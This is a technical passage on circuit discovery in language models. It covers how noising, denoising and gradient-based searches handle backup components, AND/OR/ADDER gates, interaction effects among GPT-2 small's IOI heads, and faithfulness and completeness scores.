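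The corrections also improved circuits made of edges. Zhang and Wang compared five-step scores with EAP and EAP-IG on six combinations of model and task from MIB, a benchmark for circuit searches. In five of the six, the five-step circuits were better on both of the benchmark's faithfulness measures.

### Active and dormant compensation

Whether these methods can correct for compensation depends on whether the backup has begun to respond at the clean point. Consider two alternatives to the invented backup, one with output 0.7 × s × (1 − p) and one with output 0.7 × s × (1 − p)². Both output 0 on the clean prompt and 0.7 after we ablate the primary, just like the original. Ablating the primary, the backup or both gives the same result in all three models. But the scores for the primary differ:

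| Backup's output when s = 1 | First-order drop | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Measured drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 × (1 − p) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 × (1 − p)² | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1.4 × max(0, 0.5 − p) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.3 |

The first backup responds in proportion to the loss of the primary's signal, as Ahmad and colleagues believe most compensating units do, so the ordinary gradient already accounts for it. The second responds weakly to small losses and more strongly to larger ones. Its slope at the clean point is 0 but its curvature is not, and the one-step correction captures the compensation exactly.

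The third is the original backup, which does nothing until p falls below 0.5. At p = 1 the second derivative of the output is 0, so the one-step correction adds nothing. The reliability score is also 0, the best possible value, although the estimate of 1.0 is more than three times the measured drop. The error bound behind the score assumes curvature changes gradually along the path, but the backup starts suddenly. Five steps help because two of them begin below the threshold, at p = 0.4 and p = 0.2.

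In all three models the backup itself still scores 0, because its δ is 0 and every term in the first-order, one-step and five-step formulas contains δ. Zhang and Wang's procedure flags components for correction when their estimate is exactly 0, but here the correction is also 0.

### The missing term between two components

The corrections discussed so far treat each component separately. When two components i and j are patched together, a second-order estimate also contains the off-diagonal term δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, which describes how changing one alters the effect of changing the other. Zhang and Wang leave these terms out because they do not affect a ranking of individual components, and because the number of Hessian-vector products needed for all pairs grows with the square of the number of components. With 32,000 edges, there are about 500 million pairs.

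The interaction between a primary and its backup is a term of this kind. Suppose we remove a fraction α of the primary's output and a fraction β of the backup's. On the clean prompt, the output is

y = (1 − α) + (1 − β) × b

With the proportional backup, b is 0.7α, so the mixed second derivative of y with respect to α and β is −0.7. The two separate scores leave out exactly this part of the joint effect.

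Using removal fractions matters here because in Zhang and Wang's notation the backup's δ is 0, so even the off-diagonal term would vanish. With the original threshold backup, the mixed derivative at the clean point is also 0, so including every pair would still not be enough to detect the interaction. We can detect it only by evaluating the model with more than half of the primary's signal removed.

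Zhang and Wang write that their correction "does not by itself address circuit completeness or minimality", and suggest combining it with methods that test those properties directly.

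## AND, OR and ADDER gates: combining noising and denoising searches

Most of the scores in the previous sections come from noising, which can miss components that can replace each other. A denoising search can find them. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) works out which edges each kind of search can find and proposes running both. This method suits redundant components that are all active in the intact model, but it recovers only part of a dormant backup's path.

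### Three kinds of gate

A gate consists of a receiving component and the senders whose edges lead into it. A sender counts as on if its edge carries the clean value and off if the edge carries the corrupted one. Chen and colleagues distinguish three patterns:

- In an AND gate, the receiver affects the output only if every sender is on.
- In an OR gate, the receiver has its full effect as long as at least one sender is on.
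- In an ADDER gate, each sender contributes its own share, and the receiver's effect shrinks with each sender that goes off.

Heimersheim and Nanda give an invented example of an AND gate. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" by using one attention head to copy "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the two words together. Noising either input to the neuron breaks the completion, but denoising only one input doesn't restore it, because the other is still a random word.

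Chen and colleagues also built all three gates as one-layer toy transformers, extending the OR example that Conmy and colleagues had used to test ACDC. In each gate, two attention heads with outputs a₁ and a₂ feed an MLP. Every head outputs 0 when ablated and 1 on the clean run, except the ADDER's second head, which outputs 1.5 on the clean run.

| Gate | MLP output | Drop from noising one sender | Rise from denoising one sender |
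|---|---|---|---|
| AND | max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 1) | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − max(0, 1 − a₁ − a₂) | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | max(0, a₁ + a₂) | 1 or 1.5 | 1 or 1.5 |

Noising therefore finds every edge of the AND and ADDER gates, and denoising finds every edge of the OR and ADDER gates.

### Why noising misses redundant senders

The argument for the OR gate needs only two senders, A₁ and A₂, and a receiver B that feeds the output directly:

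1. On the clean run both senders are on, so B is on.
2. Noise A₁ alone. A₂ is still on, so B stays on and the output does not change. The same holds for noising A₂ alone. A method that scores each edge with all the others intact gives both edges a score of 0.
3. A greedy search such as ACDC removes whichever sender it tests first and keeps the other, as it did in Conmy and colleagues' OR example.
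4. On the corrupted run both senders are off, so B is off. Restoring A₁ alone turns B on, and so does restoring A₂ alone. Denoising therefore finds both edges.

Step 2 doesn't depend on any approximation. Exact single-edge noising gives the same two zeros as EAP, whose gradient is also 0 at that point in the toy model. The same argument applies to AND gates if the clean and corrupted values are swapped. The table shows how many edges of each gate each search recovers, according to Chen and colleagues. "Linear" refers to gradient scores such as EAP, and "mask" to methods such as Edge Pruning.

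| Search | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising, greedy or mask | all | some | all |
| Noising, linear | all | none | all |
| Denoising, greedy or mask | some | all | all |
| Denoising, linear | none | all | all |

### The smallest faithful circuit omits redundant edges

A mask-based search adjusts all edges together, but it still keeps only one of two redundant senders because the extra edge makes the circuit larger without improving its match to the model. This omission follows from the objective, so even an exact search over every possible circuit would not prevent it. Edge Pruning should leave out a dormant backup for the same reason.

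Chen and colleagues conclude from this that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains every AND edge, every ADDER edge and one edge of each OR gate. They measure completeness by removing the circuit from the model and checking how badly the model then performs. By that measure, the smallest complete circuit contains every OR edge, every ADDER edge and one edge of each AND gate. Removing one edge disables an AND gate, but an OR gate keeps working until all its edges are removed.

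They illustrate the rule with a circuit in which A₁ and A₂ feed an AND gate, A₃ and A₄ feed an OR gate, and an ADDER combines the two results. Leaving out the edge from A₃ does not reduce faithfulness, and leaving out the edge from A₁ does not reduce completeness. The circuit needs all of the edges to be both as faithful and as complete as possible.

### Running both searches

Testing every combination of N components would take about 2ᴺ experiments. Running a noising and a denoising search at most doubles the cost of the original method. Chen and colleagues combine the two differently for each search:

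- ACDC adds up the increases in KL divergence that the edge causes in the noising run and in the denoising run, and removes the edge if the sum is below the threshold.
- EAP multiplies the difference between the corrupted and clean values by the sum of the gradients from the two runs.
- Edge Pruning learns one set of masks for noising and another for denoising, then averages them. Chen and colleagues avoid learning a single set for both objectives because the two gradients can interfere with each other.

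The combined EAP score is exactly twice the score Hanna and colleagues got by averaging the clean and corrupted gradients, so with the same metric it ranks the edges identically. Chen and colleagues add that the second gradient helps because it finds OR edges, for which the first gradient is close to zero.

Adding the scores also favours ADDER edges. Among edges with equally large effects, an ADDER edge scores in both runs, while an AND or OR edge scores in only one. With Edge Pruning, an edge whose mask is 1 for noising and 0 for denoising has an average mask value of 0.5. So at a fixed circuit size, the combined search may still drop AND and OR edges and keep weaker ADDER edges.

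### Sorting the edges into gates

Comparing the two circuits also labels each edge by gate type. An edge found only by noising belongs to an AND gate, an edge found only by denoising belongs to an OR gate, and an edge found by both belongs to an ADDER gate.

These labels are reliable only if the two circuits are similar in size. If the noising circuit has 140 edges and the denoising circuit has 60, many ADDER edges will appear only in the larger one and be labelled as AND edges. Chen and colleagues therefore scored such errors by removing one or two edges from the same receiver. In a true AND gate, removing a second edge should add almost no damage, so extra damage indicates mislabelled ADDER edges. They fixed an IOI noising circuit at 100 edges and varied the denoising circuit from 60 to 140. Errors increased among the AND edges when the denoising circuit was small and among the OR edges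 when it was large. Across three search methods and three tasks, the best ratio of noising to denoising edges was between 1.03 and 1.12, so they chose roughly equal sizes.

If the noising and denoising circuits have the same number of edges, the AND and OR groups must also be the same size, because each consists of one circuit minus the shared edges. The ratio of AND to OR edges therefore depends on how the researcher matches the circuits, as well as on the model. It also depends on the search method. Chen and colleagues found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges with ACDC, but fewer OR edges with EAP and Edge Pruning.

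The three labels do not cover every gate. Chen and colleagues say their method cannot identify XOR gates, in which the receiver is on when exactly one of two senders is on. Noising one sender changes the receiver's output, and so does denoising one, so the method would label both edges as ADDER edges.

### Removing one edge or two

Chen and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small. To check the labels on IOI, they removed one or two edges with the same receiver, 30 times for each receiver. The table shows their results for one gate of each kind, measured as the gate's remaining effect on the output in KL divergence.

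| Gate | Both edges kept | One edge removed | Both edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 or 0.36 | 0 |

The pattern is clear, but part of it follows from how the edges were selected. An edge is labeled OR only if noising did not find it, so removing it alone should have little effect. Removing both OR edges eliminates the gate's effect, which is more informative because it shows that these edges do something when their partner is missing.

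The labels also fit what is known about the IOI circuit. Among the gates that ACDC found, AND gates mostly combine heads with different functions. For example, induction heads need input from both duplicate token heads and previous token heads. OR gates mostly combine heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. Chen and colleagues also describe an OR gate in which several S-inhibition heads feed a backup name mover, so the backup's inputs are redundant. This doesn't show that the backup and a name mover form an OR gate with each other. They describe the three name movers' contributions to the final output as an ADDER gate.

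### Completeness and variation between runs

The completeness tests used IOI, Greater-Than and an agreement task in which the model must continue "Many girls insulted" with "themselves". For each search, Chen and colleagues removed noising circuits and combined circuits of the same size from the model. On all three tasks, removing the combined circuit did more damage. The table gives the KL divergence from the intact model on IOI, where a higher value means a more complete circuit. The first number in each cell is for noising and the second for the combined search.

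| Edges removed | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.62 / 0.64 | 0.51 / 0.74 | 0.56 / 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.64 / 0.71 | 0.56 / 0.73 | 0.58 / 0.69 |
| 500 | 0.71 / 0.87 | 0.65 / 0.83 | 0.67 / 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.81 / 1.03 | 0.74 / 1.02 | 1.08 / 1.13 |
| 2,000 | 1.05 / 1.22 | 0.89 / 1.24 | 1.31 / 1.41 |
| 5,000 | 1.34 / 1.46 | 1.21 / 1.48 | 1.62 / 1.73 |

EAP gained more than the other methods at most sizes, as the theory predicts for a method whose noising scores miss every OR edge. When 5,000 edges selected by noising EAP were removed, the model still chose the right name 29 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent when combined EAP selected the edges.

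Most of the improvement comes from denoising. At 1,000 edges, denoising alone reached 0.96 with both ACDC and EAP, and 1.11 with Edge Pruning. These scores are close to the combined results, and the reported standard deviations are around 0.1. In theory, denoising with ACDC or Edge Pruning should already be complete. Chen and colleagues suggest that it falls slightly short because a greedy search can miss OR gates that lie behind an AND gate, and because Edge Pruning tends to assign lower mask values to edges that share a gate.

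If a noising search keeps an arbitrary edge from each OR gate, repeated runs should return different circuits. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair disagreed (the Hamming distance). They subtracted the combined search's average distance from that of noising. On IOI with 1,000 edges, the difference was 21.8 for ACDC, 4.7 for EAP and 89.6 for Edge Pruning. It was positive at every size on all three tasks, so the combined search was always more consistent.

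The large values for ACDC and Edge Pruning fit the theory, since the OR edges that ACDC keeps depend on the order of its tests, and those that Edge Pruning keeps depend on the initial masks. The small difference for EAP must have another cause, because noising EAP should find no OR edges. These figures give the reduction in variation but not how much remains.

### Little gain in faithfulness

The combined circuits were more complete but, on average, about as faithful as noising circuits of the same size. Circuits from denoising alone were clearly less faithful. In an earlier preprint with the same title, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) conceded that the lack of a significant difference in faithfulness made it hard to show that their circuits were better, and described their contribution as mainly theoretical. The published version omits this concession but reports the same overall result.

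The theory predicts this result, because one edge of an OR gate already provides the gate's full effect, so further edges cannot make the circuit more faithful. The exception is EAP, whose circuits became much more faithful with the combined search because its noising circuits lack even that one edge.

The published version instead adds an experiment on making a model forget harmful answers. Chen and colleagues found a circuit for a dataset of harmful responses and removed that circuit. Accuracy on these responses fell from 92.74 percent to 13.21 percent with the combined method, to 29.17 percent with EAP, and to 31.44 percent with Edge Pruning. They call this a toy task and report only the loss of harmful responses, so the experiment doesn't show how much other ability the model lost.

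### A dormant backup is not a plain OR gate

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates, which would make denoising the natural way to find them. The five-edge model shows where the comparison fails. On the corrupted prompt, the signal s, the primary's output p and the backup's output b are all 0. For each edge, the table compares how much noising lowers the output with how much denoising raises it.

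| Edge | Noising, exact | Noising, gradient | Denoising, exact or gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| input→primary | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| input→backup | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| primary→backup | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| primary→output | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| backup→output | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Denoising does find a new edge, input→backup. If we restore the signal to the backup alone, the backup receives s = 1 and p = 0 and produces 1.4 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.7. The gradient on the corrupted run gives the same number, so the edge now has a high score. But backup→output still scores 0, because denoising it copies the backup's clean output, which is 0, into the corrupted run. The value 0.7 occurs in neither of the two original runs, so copying this edge's value from one to the other can't show what it carries after an ablation.

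In a plain OR gate, both senders are on in the clean run, so cutting either edge alone changes nothing, and restoring either edge alone brings back the full output. In the five-edge model, however, cutting primary→output removes the whole output, and restoring backup→output does nothing. The redundancy appears only when the primary's signal to the backup is also cut.

The gate labels also fail to describe the backup itself. With exact effects, only noising finds the primary→backup edge, so it counts as an AND edge, and only denoising finds the input→backup edge, so it counts as an OR edge. Both edges lead to the same receiver, which is neither an AND nor an OR gate because it responds when the signal is present and the primary is off.

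ACDC and Edge Pruning miss even the edge that denoising finds. ACDC tests backup→output first and removes it because the output doesn't change in either run, which fixes the edge's value at 0. Restoring input→backup then has no effect on the output, so ACDC removes that edge too. For Edge Pruning, the smallest circuit that satisfies the denoising objective exactly is again input→primary and primary→output. If these two edges keep their corrupted inputs, the output stays at 0 even when the other three carry clean values. Both searches therefore return only the primary's path, with or without denoising.

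Combined EAP returns the primary's two edges plus input→backup. Removing all three edges from the model lowers the output from 1 to 0, while removing only the primary's two edges lowers it to 0.7. The extra edge therefore makes the circuit complete by Chen and colleagues' measure. But the circuit still fails Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion because it has no path from the backup to the output. If we ablate the primary in both the circuit and the full model, the circuit outputs 0 and the full model outputs 0.7.

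Finding the backup→output edge requires two changes at once. Starting from the corrupted run, we can restore input→backup, which raises the output to 0.7, and then set backup→output to its corrupted value, which lowers it back to 0. Ablating the primary in the clean run and then cutting backup→output gives the same drop of 0.7.

A partly active backup would be easier to find, but denoising would still underestimate its effect. In the earlier variant where the backup always adds 0.4, denoising backup→output restores only that 0.4, not the 1.1 the edge carries once the primary is removed.

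## Interaction effects in the name-completion circuit

Noising and denoising can give the same component different scores even when both are measured exactly. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call this difference an interaction effect and measured it for all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Several backup heads ranked too low even though the scores came from exact activation patching, which EAP approximates, so a better approximation would not be enough to find these heads.

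### Two effects and the difference between them

The definitions compare four runs of the model. In Y(rest, M), the first argument is the prompt the model runs on, and the second is the prompt that supplies component M's output.

- NIE = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted), the drop from noising M
- PIE = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted), the rise from denoising M
- INT = NIE − PIE, the interaction

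Therefore, NIE = PIE + INT. The tems come from causal mediation analysis, where NIE stands for natural indirect effect and PIE for pure indirect effect. "Indirect" refers to the part of the input's influence that passes through M. Earlier sections called a component's NIE its total effect.

Written out in full, the interaction is

INT = Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) + Y(corrupted, corrupted)

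Epidemiologists use the same four terms to study how an exposure and an intermediate cause jointly affect a disease. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* calls the expression mediated interaction and credits the underlying decomposition to VanderWeele.

INT is negative when M contributes less with the rest of the model running on the clean prompt, and positive when M contributes more. For the senders in the previous section's toy gates, INT is −1 in the OR gate, +1 in the AND gate and 0 in the ADDER gate.

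For the primary component of the five-edge model, the four runs are:

| Prompt for the rest of the model | Prompt for the primary's output | s | p | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| clean | corrupted | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| corrupted | clean | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| corrupted | corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The NIE is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, the PIE is 1 − 0 = 1.0, and INT is −0.7. Denoising recovers the primary's full direct effect because the backup receives no signal in the corrupted run and so cannot compensate.

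All three quantities are 0 for the backup because its output is 0 on both prompts. The primary's INT therefore shows that something compensates for the primary, but not which component.

### Cross-interaction

To connect the primary with its backup, we have to ablate both. For two components A and B, Vaidvanathan and colleagues define the cross-interaction as

xINT(A, B) = Y(A ablated) + Y(B ablated) − Y(both ablated) − Y(nothing ablated)

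Cross-interaction measures how much more ablating one component reduces performance when the other has already been ablated. In the five-edge model, it is 0.7 + 1 − 0 − 1 = 0.7.

The same compensation appears as −0.7 in INT and +0.7 in xINT. INT is negative because the primary component matters less when the rest of the model is working. Each component matters more when the other is missing, which makes xINT positive.

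For a larger group, the drop from ablating all the members together equals the sum of their separate NIEs plus one cross-interaction term for every subset of two or more members. A group of 26 heads has about 67 million such subsets. Even exact single-head scores leave out all of these terms.

### Why the residual stream makes interactions common

When we patch a head, the rest of the residual stream bypasses it, including the outputs of earlier layers and of other heads in the same layer. Later components process the patched output together with the rest of the stream. LayerNorm, attention and MLPs are nonlinear, so the effect of one part of the stream can depend on the other parts.

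Vaidvanathan and colleagues approximate the interaction with a second-order expansion:

INT ≈ δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

δ_M is the change in M's output between the two prompts, and δ_B is the change in the bypass. H is again the Hessian, taken here with respect to the residual stream on the corrupted prompt. To derive the formula, they expand each of the four outputs around the corrupted run. The constant and first-order terms cancel, as do the second-order terms that involve only one of the changes. The mixed term remains, with an error that depends on third-order and higher terms.

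The approximation is 0 if the prompts leave either M or the bypass unchanged. It is also 0 if the later network is locally linear or its curvature does not couple the two changes.

In the five-edge model, the signal s is the bypass around the primary. The mixed derivative of y with respect to p and s is −1.4 on the corrupted prompt, so the formula predicts an INT of −1.4. This is twice the true size because the formula does not account for the threshold at p = 0.5, where the backup stops responding. The proportional backup from the section on corrected gradients outputs 0.7 × s × (1 − p), and with that backup the formula gives exactly −0.7.

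The formula also suggests that interactions are small when the two prompts are similar. The first version of the paper supports this with rank correlations between the heads' NIE and PIE, where 1 means that both scores rank the heads in the same order. The correlation was 0.99 for subject-verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt changes one word from singular to plural. For IOI, it was 0.92 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.51 when it used three unrelated names. For Greater-Than, it was 0.52. The revised version reports correlations as low as 0.15, in GPT-2 medium.

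Choosing a corrupted prompt closer to the original makes the two rankings agree more, but it also hides part of the circuit. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the names, it still contains a repeated name, so the heads that detect repetition behave much the same on both prompts and neither score ranks them highly.

### How noising and denoising rank the IOI heads

The main experiment used 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, with three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. The table gives the results for 12 of the 26 circuit heads, in units of logit difference. The ranks run from the most positive effect to the most negative.

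| Head | Role | PIE | Rank | NIE | Rank | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 1 | 0.294 | 12 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | 2 | −0.473 | 142 | −1.558 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 | 3 | 0.378 | 10 | −0.443 |
| 10.10 | Backup | 0.481 | 4 | 0.113 | 20 | −0.368 |
| 10.6 | Backup | 0.309 | 5 | 0.177 | 15 | −0.132 |
| 10.1 | Backup | 0.257 | 6 | 0.110 | 21 | −0.146 |
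| 9.0 | Backup | 0.076 | 12 | −0.024 | 128 | −0.100 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 133 | 1.214 | 1 | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 19 | 1.082 | 2 | 1.062 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 63 | 0.544 | 5 | 0.544 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 62 | 0.451 | 7 | 0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 144 | −1.249 | 144 | 0.365 |

The three name movers have the three highest PIEs, but noising captures only a fraction of their effect. Head 9.9's score falls by almost nine tenths. Ablating 9.6 alone raises the logit difference, so the rest of the model more than compensates for the loss. This weakens the argument that a primary component stays detectable because compensation is only partial. A search that ranks heads by absolute effect, as EAP does for edges, would still keep 9.6, which ranks ninth, but the sign of its effect would make this name mover appear to work against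 the correct answer.

The four backup heads in the table are the ones most like name movers. They rank 4th to 12th by PIE. By NIE, three of them rank between 15th and 26th, and only 9.0 falls further, to 128th. Rankings on individual prompts can differ a lot from these averages. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the PIE's standard deviation across prompts is larger than its average size.

Denoising has the opposite weakness, giving almost no credit to the nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads, which signal to later heads that "John" is a repeat. Noising ranks all nine in the top 26, but denoising ranks only 5.5 there. The corrupted prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so the name movers have no "Mary" to copy. Restoring the signal to avoid a repeated name therefore hardly changes the logit difference.

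The top 26 heads by NIE include 19 of the 26 heads in the published circuit, and the top 26 by PIE include 14.

The type of ablation affects some of these scores too. The first version of the paper replaced each head's output with its average over corrupted prompts, while the revised version replaced it with the head's output on the matching corrupted prompt. The NIE of head 9.9 rose only from 0.237 to 0.294, but that of duplicate token head 0.10 fell from 0.390 to 0.172.

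### Which backup heads respond to losing the name movers

A negative INT means that a head contributes less while the rest of the model is working, which may suggest that the head is a backup. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested this by measuring each backup's cross-interaction with all three name movers, which they ablated together. Adding that value to the head's NIE gives its effect when the name movers are ablated.

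| Backup head | INT | Effect in the intact model (NIE) | Cross-interaction with the name movers | Effect without the name movers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2 | 0.002 | −0.359 | 0.596 | 0.237 |
| 10.2 | −0.074 | 0.052 | 0.260 | 0.312 |
| 10.6 | −0.132 | 0.177 | 0.097 | 0.274 |
| 11.9 | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.066 | 0.111 |
| 9.7 | 0.181 | 0.336 | 0.028 | 0.364 |
| 10.1 | −0.146 | 0.110 | 0.017 | 0.127 |
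| 9.0 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 0.009 | −0.015 |
| 10.10 | −0.368 | 0.113 | −0.015 | 0.098 |

The published list of backups therefore combines two kinds of head. Heads such as 10.2 matter much more after the name movers are ablated, as the word "backup" implies. Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 have clearly negative INTs, but their effects hardly change after the ablation, and 9.0 comes too early in the model to respond to it.

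Heads 10.10 and 10.1 could respond to the name movers in layer 9, so their results are more surprising. They may still contribute more along their direct edges to the output after the knockout. Wang and colleagues measured direct effects, while these figures also include the reactions of later components, which can offset an increase. Wang and colleagues also selected backups by the size of their effect after the knockout, so a head could be selected even if its effect had not grown.

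These two heads must interact with something other than the name movers, and negative head 11.10 is one candidate. On the clean prompt, it can attend to "Mary" and suppress part of what an earlier head adds. It cannot do so on the corrupted prompt, which doesn't contain "Mary". This difference alone would make a head's PIE larger than its NIE. Vaidvanathan and colleagues do not report testing this explanation.

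Head 11.2 is the clearest example of why INT cannot detect backups. It has the largest cross-interaction of the eight but an INT of almost 0. In the intact model it favours "John" and so lowers the logit difference, but when the name movers are removed it raises it. INT compares the state where the rest of the model is clean with the state where the rest is corrupted, whereas the head's response appears in a third state, where only the name movers are missing. The dormant backup in the five-edge model has an INT of 0 for the same reason.

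Ablating one name mover at a time would not reliably reveal this response either. The cross-interaction of head 11.2 with head 9.9 alone is 0.008, too small to distinguish from 0. Of the single backups paired with 9.9, head 10.2 has the largest value, 0.146, which is about 6 percent of the size of 9.9's own INT.

Denoising can help choose which heads to ablate together. In this circuit, it ranks the three name movers first without any prior knowledge of their role. A researcher could ablate the top few heads by PIE and then measure the others again. Gong and colleagues propose a search based on this kind of conditional measurement, which captures interactions of every order without listing the subsets. But the choice of group still matters, and denoising may not identify the right one in a circuit whose primary components depend on other inputs.

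### Chains, opposition and redundancy

Cross-interaction can also be negative, which usually indicates that one component depends on another. Ablating induction head 5.5 reduces performance by 1.082 and ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 reduces it by 1.214, but their cross-interaction is −0.503, so ablating both reduces it by only 1.793. Head 8.6 uses the signal that 5.5 provides, so ablating 5.5 already removes part of 8.6's contribution. Cross-interaction is negative for all 36 pairings of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head.

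A positive cross-interaction does not prove that two heads are redundant. Head 8.6 and negative head 10.7 have opposite effects, yet their cross-interaction is +0.630. Head 10.7 lowers the logit difference by 1.249 with 8.6 in place, but by only 0.619 without it. This fits copy suppression, because 10.7 has less to suppress when the name movers predict "Mary" less strongly. To interpret a cross-interaction, a researcher therefore also needs the sign of each head's own effect.

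Vaidvanathan and colleagues also found signs of redundancy in the Greater-Than circuit, which earlier researchers had described without ablating groups of components. Ablating the MLP in layer 1 lowers the logit difference by 0.374, and ablating the MLP in layer 2 lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. The MLPs in layers 2 and 3 also have a positive cross-interaction of 0.134. The circuit's original description presents the early MLPs mainly as a chain, which would make both interactions negative.

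Gong and colleagues provide separate evidence of interaction effects in the IOI circuit. The effects of ablating the three name movers and eight backups one at a time add up to 0.67, but ablating all eleven heads together lowers the logit difference by 1.30. For a random set of eleven heads, the effects were roughly additive.

### Removing 26 heads does more damage than removing all 144

The same non-additivity affects ablations of whole circuits. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small lowers the logit difference by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 heads in the published circuit lowers it by 4.75.

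The 3.68 figure should be close to the full difference between the clean and corrupted outputs, because only attention heads move information between token positions. If all of them output their corrupted values, the final position receives nothing about "Mary" or "John", and the model makes the same prediction as on the corrupted prompt.

If we ablate only the circuit, the other 118 heads still process the clean prompt and push the prediction towards "John". Ablating them as well raises the logit difference by 1.07. A plausible reason is that "John" occurs twice in the prompt, so heads that copy earlier names regardless of whether they are repeated would tend to favour it. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, also found that knocking out the IOI circuit had a larger effect than knocking out the complete model.

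The damage from removing a circuit therefore can't be read as a share of the behaviour, since dividing 4.75 by 3.68 would attribute 129 percent of the behaviour to the 26 heads. This also complicates tests that treat more damage as evidence of a more complete circuit, including the one Chen and colleagues used to compare noising with combined searches.

We can't judge the amount of compensation from the circuit's total. The NIEs of the 26 heads add up to 5.66, while ablating the heads together gives an effect of 4.75. The negative interactions within chains of heads evidently outweigh the positive ones between name movers and backups, so the total can hide compensation that would show up in a smaller group.

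### Compiled benchmarks contain little interaction

Researchers often validate circuit searches on compiled Tracr models. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured interactions in 129 compiled programs and found essentially none in 99 of them. In such a model, noising and denoising give the same scores, and the effects of single components almost fully describe the mechanism. A search can therefore recover the circuit perfectly without having to handle backup components.

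Piecewise linearity rules out interactions only if the patches stay within one linear piece. The first version of the paper omitted this condition when it argued that interactions must vanish in all Tracr models because they are piecewise linear. The toy OR gate is piecewise linear, yet its senders have an INT of −1 because patching crosses the point where the MLP's output stops changing. The 30 remaining programs are a reason to measure interactions rather than assume there are none.

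Shi and colleagues found a similar contrast when they tested six known circuits. They asked whether each circuit performs as well as the full model, whether removing it eliminates the model's ability to do the task, and whether it is free of unnecessary edges. Two hard-coded Tracr circuits met all three standards, and the IOI circuit met none.

More realistic benchmarks do not necessarily solve the problem. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) contains 86 small transformers trained to implement known circuits, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of IOI. Their weights look much more like those of ordinary trained models. The figure of 99 out of 129 programs was measured on the compiled originals, so it does not apply to these transformers.

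But the training procedure discourages undocumented backups. It repeatedly replaces a circuit component's output with the value that component takes on another input, and penalises the model if its answer differs from the original program's answer after the same replacement. Suppose the original program contained only the primary from the five-edge model. Ablating the primary should then bring the output to 0, and a backup that restored it to 0.7 would incur a penalty. Training also penalises components outside the circuit if replacing their outputs changes the answer, but this second penalty alone would not catch a dormant backup.

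On 16 of these models, Gupta and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between ACDC and EAP-IG, but ordinary EAP did significantly worse than ACDC. Syed and colleagues had found EAP ahead of ACDC on IOI, so the methods' ranking depends on the models used to test them. Gupta and colleagues also found very small gradients in their models, which may explain EAP's poor results even without compensation by backup components.

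They describe their benchmark as a worst-case test, arguing that a method that fails on such simple models will not work on large ones. This is a reasonable way to reject methods, but a good score does not show that a method can handle backup components. The 30 compiled programs with measurable interactions would make a harder test, although a researcher would first have to establish which interactions come from redundancy and which from components that depend on each other.

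## Faithfulness and completeness scores: which ones reveal a missing or overrated backup

A circuit search returns a list of edges even when it has missed a backup or mistaken one for the primary, so researchers judge the result with a separate score. They usually use faithfulness, which compares the circuit with the intact model. In the five-edge model, a circuit that omits the backup is perfectly faithful, and a circuit with only the backup still scores 70 percent. Scores based on removing part of the model can reveal both errors, but only if the researcher removes the right part.

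### The formulas on four circuits

Let F(C) be the average measure of the behaviour, such as the logit difference, when we ablate everything outside circuit C. F(M) is the full model's value, and F(∅) is the value when we ablate every edge. With corrupted-value ablation, F(∅) equals the model's result on the corrupted prompts. Wang and colleagues report faithfulness as the plain gap |F(M) − F(C)|. Hanna and colleagues rescale it to compare tasks whose measures have different ranges:

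faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

A perfect match gives 1, or 100 percent, but nothing stops the value from exceeding 1.

For completeness, Wang and colleagues remove the same set K of the circuit's components from both the circuit and the model:

incompleteness = |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

The backslash means "without". In a complete circuit, this gap is small for every possible K.

Damage is what the model loses when we remove the circuit from it:

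damage = (F(M) − F(M∖C)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

Damage is a special case of the completeness test. When K is the whole circuit, removing it leaves the circuit empty, and the incompleteness, as a share of F(M) − F(∅), equals |1 − damage|.

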